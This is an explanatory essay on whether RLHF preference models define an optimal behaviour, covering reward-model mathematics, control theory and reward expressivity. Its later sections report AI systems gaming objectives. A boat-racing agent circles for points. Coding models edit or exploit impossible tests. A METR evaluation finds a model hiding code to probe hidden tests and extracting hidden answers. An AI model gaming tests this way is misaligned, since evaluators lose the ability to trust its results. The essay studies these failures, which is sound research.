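# Whether learned human preference models define an optimal behaviour

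## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. They fit a model of human preferences to these judgements, use it to score the system's outputs, and train the system to score well. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, wrote that most functions for reward or cost "can return an explicit optimal behavior, whereas models of human preferences cannot". A November 2026 copy of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still contains the sentence word for word.

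If the claim is right, developers who train a chatbot this way are working towards an optimum that doesn't exist, and it is unclear what they mean when they call the result optimised. But the three authors don't prove the claim or define "optimal behavior". They place the claim at the end of a short history of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most of the argument for it has to come from the surrounding pages and from Lambert's other writing.

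### Why preferences might be different

Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control theory. In control theory, an engineer defines a cost, such as the energy a machine uses in one run, and for some problems can work out the best controller exactly. Games similarly provide a reward. These costs and rewards are fixed functions, so the same action in the same situation always returns the same number. They also have what Lambert and colleagues call a "finite notion of success", such as the least energy a physical system could use over an episode.

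A score learned from human choices has no such anchor. Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, in March 2023 that preference models are "entirely relative". They learn that one text should score above another. Apart from what the underlying language model learned from its original training text, nothing outside the comparisons determines what a given score means.

The choices also come from many people, who care to different degrees about honesty, tone, length, format and plain taste, yet the model has to return one number. Lambert compares this to learning a reward function in a world with several rewards and no labels showing which one is active at a given moment.

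People's preferences also change. A labeller who has read two hundred answers in an afternoon may want something different from the next one than she wanted from the first, but the usual training treats each judgement as independent. Lambert draws on well-documented effects from research on recommendation systems: people come to like what they see often, they return to activities that have rewarded them, and their pleasure in any change fades.

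A result from decision theory would still justify the single number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, one utility function represents them, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. The conditions include completeness (she can compare any two options) and transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that "essentially none" of the conditions hold in practice, so developers use the optimisers of reinforcement learning without its guarantees.

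These are serious worries about what the score represents, but it is less clear that they are reasons to think no behaviour scores highest. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher's summary of the relevant chapter, concludes that RLHF is a useful approximation that will never be fully "solved", which is a milder claim than the sentence itself.

### From a human choice to a trained model

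Lambert treats the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the foundation of modern RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text from the internet. It hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting model, which later sections call the reference policy. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. For a language model, it is the probability the model assigns to each possible response to a prompt.

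The next step is to collect comparisons. In an example from Lambert's book, the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and a person reads two poems and picks one. There is no fact to check her choice against, as there would be if the prompt had asked for the name of a president. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which made efficient use of their reading because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts. Two trained labellers looking at the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time.

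From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a learned function that gives an output a single score. They took a language model, removed the final layer, which would have predicted the next piece of text, and had the network output one number instead. Training moves that number up for the poem the person picked and down for the one she rejected. (A preference model is any learned predictor of human choices between outputs; a reward model is the kind that works through one score per output.)

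The last step is policy training. The system receives a prompt and writes one response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the episode ends. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI did this on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, training a new reward model, and training the policy again.

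Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, the measure the researchers cared about most. So the 2023 claim can't sensibly mean that preference training has no direction. More recent training methods rely less on human preferences. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, most of the reinforcement learning uses rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The final stage adds preference reward models to refine the result.

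In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is usually part of the environment, and the designer has to take it as given. In RLHF, the developers build the reward themselves from data, and they could have built a different one.

### What a score means

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then the probability that a person prefers A is

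$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one goldfish poem scores 3 and the other scores 2. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose the first poem 73% of the time. Add 5 to both scores, so that they become 8 and 7, and the prediction is still 73%. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A difference of 3 means about 95%.

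The scores are relative in the sense that their zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, so before policy training they shifted all the scores to make the labellers' own written demonstrations average 0. They could have chosen any other number. Such a shift doesn't change how the responses rank, so the lack of a natural zero doesn't by itself rule out a highest-scoring response.

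Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the choices people made. For each comparison it is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the two poems above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring poem and 1.31 if she chose the other. Lowering the average loss therefore means raising the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Equation 1 in the 2023 paper has the sign reversed. It gives the loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}})$, and a reward model that minimised this would learn to score rejected responses higher. The sign is correct in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Lambert and colleagues cite for the formula, and in Lambert's textbook. The mistake is in the notation and doesn't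 affect the argument.

### Two ways to push the score up

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. The highest score tends to rise with n because there are more responses to choose from, while the language model does not change.

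Policy training does alter the language model, and developers want to know by how much. Their usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which tells how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, on a given prompt, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

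where the sum runs over all responses $y$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability. Say the reference policy produces each of our two poems half the time, and training moves this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then about 0.37 nats. Measured in the opposite direction, from the trained policy to the reference, it comes to about 0.51, which is why it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. Lambert called it one in a lecture and had to issue a correction.

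In policy training, developers typically subtract a multiple of this divergence from the score and maximise what is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model's starting point. A smaller $\beta$ lets the optimiser move the model further to raise the score. The penalty is there because optimising the score too hard can produce responses that people like less.

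### The literal claim fails

We can now read the 2023 sentence literally, at least for reward models. For a given prompt and maximum response length, a language model can give only finitely many responses, because it writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The reward model assigns each response a real number. Any finite collection of real numbers has a largest member, so at least one response has the highest score.

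A policy that always gives the top-scoring response to each prompt is optimal. On each prompt, another policy's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of its responses, which can't exceed the top score. So at least one optimal policy exists, and there are several if responses tie for the top score.

The argument needs a cap on response length. Without one, scores might run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it, so that for any response some longer one would score higher. Working systems stop after some number of tokens, so I would not rest the claim on this case. The argument also needs a score for each response, so it doesn't cover a preference model that predicts each choice directly from the pair.

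The difficulty of finding a best response doesn't separate preferences from rewards. Someone could defend the sentence by stressing the word "return", since a best response may exist even if nobody can produce it. With a list of 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens, far too many to score one by one, and there is no formula for finding the best one directly from a neural network. But nobody can compute optimal play on the full Go board either, even though Go has a definite reward, a win. Lambert and colleagues count Go among the successes on the reward side of their distinction.

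### Five tests for an optimum

There is more than one thing to ask of an optimum, however, and the claim might still be right in some other sense. Five tests keep the senses apart:

1. Existence: some policy attains the highest value of the stated objective.
2. Determinacy: the preference data fix which policy that is.
3. Representability: one score per output can reproduce the preferences.
4. Validity: the best-scoring policy is the one people want.
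5. Stability: the optimum stays the same as people, and the system's effect on them, change.

The finite-set argument concerns only existence. The reasons Lambert and colleagues give mostly concern the other tests. Drifting preferences threaten stability. Combining many people's wishes into one number is a problem for representability, and also for validity if the compromise is something none of them wanted.

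Determinacy is the least obvious of the five. Even unlimited data may not determine which behaviour is optimal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for a setting in which people compare short stretches of a system's behaviour. An infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons identifies the optimal policies if people judge each stretch by regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal decisions, but is not guaranteed to do so if they simply add up the reward within each stretch. Which policies the data identify therefore depends partly on how people choose, and developers have to make an assumption about that before they fit any scores.

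## Explicit objectives: a control problem and a boat race

The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory that an engineer can solve with a little algebra. Lambert and colleagues probably had this kind of problem in mind when they contrasted cost functions with models of human preferences.

### A cost with an exact answer

Suppose a room is $x$ degrees away from its target temperature, and at each step a controller changes the temperature by $u$:

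$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)$$

The engineer wants a small error $x$, but each correction $u$ takes energy, so she chooses to minimise the sum of $x^2 + u^2$ over all future steps. The lecture notes *Linear quadratic regulator* point out that these aims usually compete, because a large correction removes the error quickly but uses more energy.

The lowest possible cost from an error of $x$ must have the form $Px^2$ for some number $P$, since doubling the starting error and every correction multiplies the cost by four. The best correction minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from wherever the correction leads:

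$$Px^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 \,\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x$. Putting this back into the equation leaves $P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}$, which simplifies to

$$P^2 = P + 1$$

Control theorists call this a Riccati equation. Its roots are about 1.618 and −0.618. The cost is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so $P \approx 1.618$ and the best control is $u = -0.618x$. Starting from an error of 1 degree, the controller reduces the error to 0.38, then 0.15, then 0.06, and so on, at a total cost of 1.618. Removing the whole error in one step would cost 2, and halving it at every step would cost 1.667.

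No cleverer sequence does better. For any corrections with a finite total cost, completing the square gives

$$\text{total cost} = 1.618\,x(0)^2 + 2.618 \sum_t \big(u(t) + 0.618\,x(t)\big)^2$$

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every correction follows the rule. So exactly one behaviour is best, and the formula also gives how much worse any other behaviour is.

Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, work through the same system over six steps, starting at 9 with a target of 10. They solve it backwards from the end. The share of the error to remove is 0 at the last step, because a correction there costs effort and no later step benefits. At earlier steps it is 1/2, 3/5, 8/13, 21/34 and 55/89, which are ratios of Fibonacci numbers and approach 0.618. (Their cost carries a factor of 1/2,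 which doesn't affect the best controls.)

The engineer still had to decide how much a degree of error matters compared with a unit of effort. Doubling the weight on effort lowers the share from 0.618 to 0.5, according to the general formula of Byström and colleagues. Parents with a newborn and a landlord with a large heating bill would want different weights, and the Riccati equation gives an exact solution for each.

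### No best behaviour, or too many

Writing the objective down doesn't guarantee that a best behaviour exists. Hordijk and Tijms (1972), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, constructed a problem in which a decision-maker can either stop or wait at each step. Their costs are negative, so it is easier to think of payments. Say a payment loses half its value for each step of delay, and stopping at step $n$ pays $(1 - 1/n)\,2^n$. Seen from step 1, that payment is worth

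$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Stopping at step 2 is worth 1, at step 10 it is worth 1.8, and at step 100 it is worth 1.98. Waiting one more step before stopping always improves the result, but a person who waits forever gets nothing. The values approach 2, but no rule reaches it, even one that tosses coins or uses the whole history.

The example depends on payments that grow without limit. Hordijk and Tijms cite earlier proofs that such problems have an optimal rule when costs are bounded. Real systems have bounded costs, so the example is a weak reason to doubt that written objectives have optima, just as endless responses were a weak reason to doubt that reward models have them.

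Ties are much more common. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger three squares east and three squares north, and every move costs 1. It can order its six moves in 20 ways, and all 20 routes cost 6, even though some may cross the owner's flower bed. The cost function fully determines the set of optimal routes, but the route the robot takes depends on a detail of the software, such as which direction the programmer listed first.

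### Goals that no reward can express

The owner could break the tie by adding a penalty for the flower bed, but for some goals no adjustment of this kind is enough. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of events. They proved that each kind includes goals that, in some environments, no Markov reward can express.

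One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always north, always east and so on) score higher than all the others.

A smaller example of theirs, with two states and two actions, makes the reason easier to see. Picture two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The agent visits each room once and should press red in one and blue in the other. Let $r_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and $r_2$ and $b_2$ those in the second. Both acceptable policies have to reach the best score, $M$:

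$$r_1 + b_2 = b_1 + r_2 = M$$

The four rewards add up to $2M$, so the two unacceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue, also score a total of $2M$. Neither can score more than $M$, so each scores exactly $M$, and all four policies tie.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that, for a given goal and finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some goals were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible goals rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. More goals were expressible under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies score differently as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The button goal is still inexpressible under the looser standard, because the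 acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair always have the same total.

A reward that can depend on the past does help. For example, the designer could give one point if the second press differs from the first. Unlike the standard written reward, an RLHF reward model can already do this, because it scores a whole response at the end.

### What the reward hypothesis requires

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that reward can express any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference between histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward represents the preference if and only if the preference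 satisfies five axioms.

Four of these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, she finds some gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.

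The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. If the same event comes before two possible futures, it can shrink the preference between them, even to nothing, but can't reverse it. When all five axioms hold, the utility of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the event and $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on what follows. The buttons break this axiom. After a red press, blue is the better choice, and after a blue press, red is.

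Other sensible goals violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average speed that keeps its average safety score at 0 or above. A fast route with speed 10 and safety −1 violates the limit, so the firm prefers a slow one with speed 5 and safety 0. The firm then considers alternating each route with a careful one that has speed 0 and safety 1. The fast mixture averages speed 5 and safety 0, which is allowed, while the slow mixture averages speed 2.5. The firm now prefers the fast mixture, so adding the same alternative to both options has reversed its preference. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample with this structure, and no single reward can reproduce such preferences.

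Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards characterises it. For the buttons, one score could count red presses and another blue presses, with a minimum of 1 on each. But the agent would then be meeting requirements rather than maximising a number.

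These limits apply to goals, however the designer arrives at a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. Writing the reward by hand doesn't help an engineer whose aims include justice and mercy but who can't rank one against the other. Lambert's complaint that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions fail in practice therefore counts against handwritten rewards too. In reply to a similar objection, Bowling and colleagues argue that irrational behaviour doesn't prove a goal is incoherent, because people can pursue a coherent goal irrationally. That is fair, but their theorem assumes coherent goals and gives no evidence that people have them.

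### The boat that didn't finish

A designer can also choose the wrong reward for a goal that is easy to express. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

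The agent learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

The optimiser had worked as designed. According to OpenAI, circling earned more points than was possible by completing the course normally, so a normal finish can't be the optimum for this score. DeepMind (2020) calls circling the optimal policy, but OpenAI's post doesn't establish that, because some other strategy might score higher still.

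If only a win is rewarded, an untrained agent may almost never win and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way. DeepMind uses CoastRunners to show how these additions can change which policy is optimal.

A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* makes this hard to rule out in advance. Call two rewards unhackable if raising the expected score on one never lowers it on the other. When an agent can use any policy, including ones that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. For any other pair, the theorem proves that some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other, but not that training will find it. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs do exist. The theorem applies whether people wrote the reward or a model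 learned it.

OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy for the flawed explicit reward, and thought that a very small amount of it might have kept the boat from going in circles.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests seem to give programming a better explicit objective, though passing them is still a stand-in for solving the problem. A developer writes the tests, a computer runs them, and the code passes or fails, so nobody has to say which of two programs they prefer. This is part of the appeal of training reasoning models on answers that a program can check.

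*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured the gap by making coding tasks impossible. In some versions one expected value in the tests is wrong, and in others an added test contradicts an existing one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, explains that no correct solution can pass the altered tests, so a pass counts as a hack. The strictest prompt tells the model to report the contradiction and leave the tests alone. *ImpossibleBench* found that leading models frequently cheated, and that stronger models generally cheated more.

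The rate of hacking in *ImpossibleBench* depends heavily on the setup. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for such behaviour, cites *ImpossibleBench* results of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the models worked with a full set of tools. It also objects that many of the counted hacks consisted of correcting the faulty test, which broke an explicit instruction but which a good programmer might well do. Keeping some tests hidden from the model is not a complete defence, because *EvilGenie* found incorrect solutions that passed the hidden tests as well.

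Newer models still try to exploit solvable tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty tasks and recorded suspicious patterns on all but two of the tasks. More models tended to attempt exploits on the harder tasks. The paper also reports that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour users had complained about in earlier ones. Counting the attempts took judgement, since every model triggered the same warning on one task and the paper concludes that this was more plausibly ordinary engineering.

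In June 2026 the problem made one measurement nearly unusable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

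METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

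METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, with a much wider interval (13 to 11,400) because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

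All three figures come from explicit rules applied to one set of runs, and they differ by a factor of more than 20. Only the rule that gives 270 hours requires no judgement about what counts as cheating. METR was evaluating the model, not training it, so the result doesn't show that anyone optimised GPT-5.6 Sol for these tests. METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

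### The fair comparison

A written objective usually has an optimum, though several policies may tie for it. Anyone with the formula can, in principle, work out which of two policies scores higher without asking anyone else. The answer stays the same unless someone rewrites the objective, and people can see when that happens. Explicit functions therefore do well on existence, determinacy and stability. CoastRunners and the coding tests show that they can still fail on validity, and more computing power would not have made the boat finish the race.

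It would be unfair to compare the exact solution of the temperature problem with a chatbot's worst behaviour. A reward model is also a fixed function once developers stop training it. It differs from the engineer's cost function because people inferred it from choices instead of writing it down. Inference can go wrong in ways that writing can't, because the choices may be too few, inconsistent or out of date. Written rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer, fall somewhere between the two.

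It helps to compare a learned reward with one that somebody could have written for the same task. For a boat race, "finish first" is a good start. Nobody has an equivalent for a good poem about a goldfish. A formula that counted rhymes would have a well-defined optimum, but few people would want to read the poem that achieved it.

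## Robots and Atari players trained from human comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for a backflip in terms of a simulated robot's joint angles and speeds, but easy to watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do another.

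Others had learned rewards from comparisons before, but in much simpler settings. The backflip had no score to check it against, but the researchers also trained agents on 15 tasks that had a reward. They hid the reward during training and used it afterwards to measure how well the agents had done.

### Learning a task from short clips

Three processes ran at the same time. In one, the agent acted in its simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more predicted reward. In another, a person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. In the third, software kept refitting the reward model to the answers so far. People typically took three to five seconds per pair.

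The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the researchers put each clip's total score into the Bradley–Terry formula. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. When the total scores differ by 1, this assumption lowers the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring clip from 73% to 71%.

To save human effort, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward models on different samples of people's answers and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

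### Checking against the hidden reward

Eight of the 15 tasks were simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged "ant" walk, and seven were Atari games. For each task, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward, some on answers from people, and some on answers from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. They then measured all the agents by the true reward.

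With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered by the program, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent got useful feedback earlier. On the ant task, people's answers worked much better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an ant that was standing upright.

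The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on the program's answers matched or came close to true-reward training on Pong and BeamRider, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. The agent trained on human answers failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human answers did better than one trained on the true reward with a standard algorithm. An untrained agent rarely passes another car by luck, but people gave it credit for getting closer to one.

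Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks. The agents may have fallen short of the best possible policy under either reward, so similar results don't prove that the two rewards have the same optimum. Still, the results are good evidence that training on a model of human preferences can produce behaviour about as good as training on an explicit reward. In most of these tasks, though, people judged progress towards a goal that somebody had already written down.

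### When the comparisons stop early

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so the same rally went on forever. The program made the comparisons in this test, so human error can't explain the agent's behaviour.

The reward model learned only part of the true reward from clips of the agent's early play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips hadn't covered. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

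Even many comparisons don't solve the problem if the clips don't show the behaviour that matters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons on each of three simulated robot tasks. They generated the answers from a known true reward, so they could check both the reward model and the policy trained on it.

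| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so the rules "bring the spoon closer to the mouth" and "move the spoon further back" predicted almost the same choices. The reward model learned something like the second rule, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

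The learned reward gave this policy a score of 277, against 124 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward, not from poor optimisation. Accuracy on unseen comparisons shows only how well a learned reward ranks clips similar to those in the data, and optimisation tends to produce different ones. In some of Tien and colleagues' experiments, raising this accuracy made the resulting policy worse. The same problem occurs with language models, where reward models that agree on test data can disagree after optimisation.

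The obvious remedy is to ask for more comparisons as the policy changes, but an agent that learns its reward while optimising it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent can have a reason to steer the process towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. For example, a household robot might earn more reward by persuading its owner to ask for an easier job. The paper proposes a condition called unriggability that rules out this kind of steering.

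### What a comparison fixes

Suppose ten people compare clips A and B, and nine choose A. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts A with probability 0.9, which requires a score difference of

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

As with the two poems, adding the same number to both scores would fit equally well.

Now suppose people also compare clips C and D, with the same result, but nobody compares either of them with A or B. Adding 100 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change any prediction about the pairs people saw, but it puts C's score far above A's. A chain of comparisons linking the two pairs would determine how their scores relate. Without one, that depends on how the neural network generalises from one clip to another.

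If all ten people choose A, no finite score difference $d$ fits best. The probability of ten wins in a row is $\sigma(d)^{10}$, which is about 0.35 when $d$ is 2.2, 0.94 when $d$ is 5, and 0.9995 when $d$ is 10. It rises towards 1 as $d$ grows but never reaches it, so a larger difference always fits better.

This resembles the stopping problem of Hordijk and Tijms, in which no best behaviour exists, but here only the fitted reward fails to exist. Any positive difference in reward between the clips makes A better than B, so an agent choosing between them should still choose A.

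Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time doesn't keep the scores finite. The predicted probability then can't rise above 95%, so any win rate of 95% or more has no finite best fit. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights in the neural network, and this kind of penalty does keep scores finite. A simple version adds a small multiple of $d^2$ to the total loss for the ten comparisons. The best difference is then 4.7 if the multiple is 0.01 and 6.6 if it is 0.001. A appears better either way, but how much better depends on the multiple the developer chose.

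### When a constant changes the goal

The arbitrary constant can matter too, because the agent adds up its reward over time. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. It does best by arriving as quickly as possible. If we add 2 points to every step, the van gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards, because the extra 2 per step cancels out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that without a fix for this problem, learning from either simulated or human comparisons went catastrophically badly in tasks of varying length.

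The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a different reason. Ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted the agent to be guided only by human feedback.

### Which ambiguities leave the optimum alone

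Data can determine the optimal policies without determining a unique reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward don't affect a given kind of data, and which don't affect the optimal policies. The ambiguity in the reward is harmless if every change that doesn't affect the data also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

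One harmless change is potential shaping. A designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Over a long run, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it loses on leaving. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that. For example, a designer could pay a robot for each step towards its charger and fine it for each step away without changing which routes are best, provided that she sets the payments by this formula.

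Skalse and colleagues proved that if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons of whole runs determine the reward function except for potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach. Neither exception affects which policies are optimal.

If people can also compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip, the ambiguity from reward shaping disappears too. An empty clip has a total reward of zero, so comparing it with a single step fixes that step's reward exactly. This comparison is useful in a proof but would be odd to ask a contractor to make.

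These results depend on people making mistakes. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0 or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If winning has a reward of 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should take the safe option. In both cases, someone who always picks the clip with more reward prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so her answers don't show whether the agent should gamble.

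An imperfect rater can be more informative than a perfect one, but only if her mistakes have the form the researchers assume. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the payoffs are divided by ten to make the numbers easier to read, she picks the win over the safe option 75% of the time when the win pays 1.1 and 71% of the time when it pays 0.9. With enough answers, the researchers can tell the two gambles apart. A rater who errs 5% of the time whatever the difference in payoffs gives them no information about the size of that difference.

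In some other environments, perfectly consistent comparisons of clips are enough to determine any reward up to a change of scale, which doesn't affect the optimal behaviour. Asking people to compare gambles, instead of the gambles' outcomes, also supplies the missing information.

Skalse and colleagues list the main limits of their results: real datasets are finite, people rarely choose exactly as the assumed model requires, and the guarantees apply only to a fixed environment. If a robot learned its reward in a building where it could never reach the stairs, the comparisons do not constrain the reward for using stairs at all. This matters once the robot moves to a building where it can reach them.

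### What people compare

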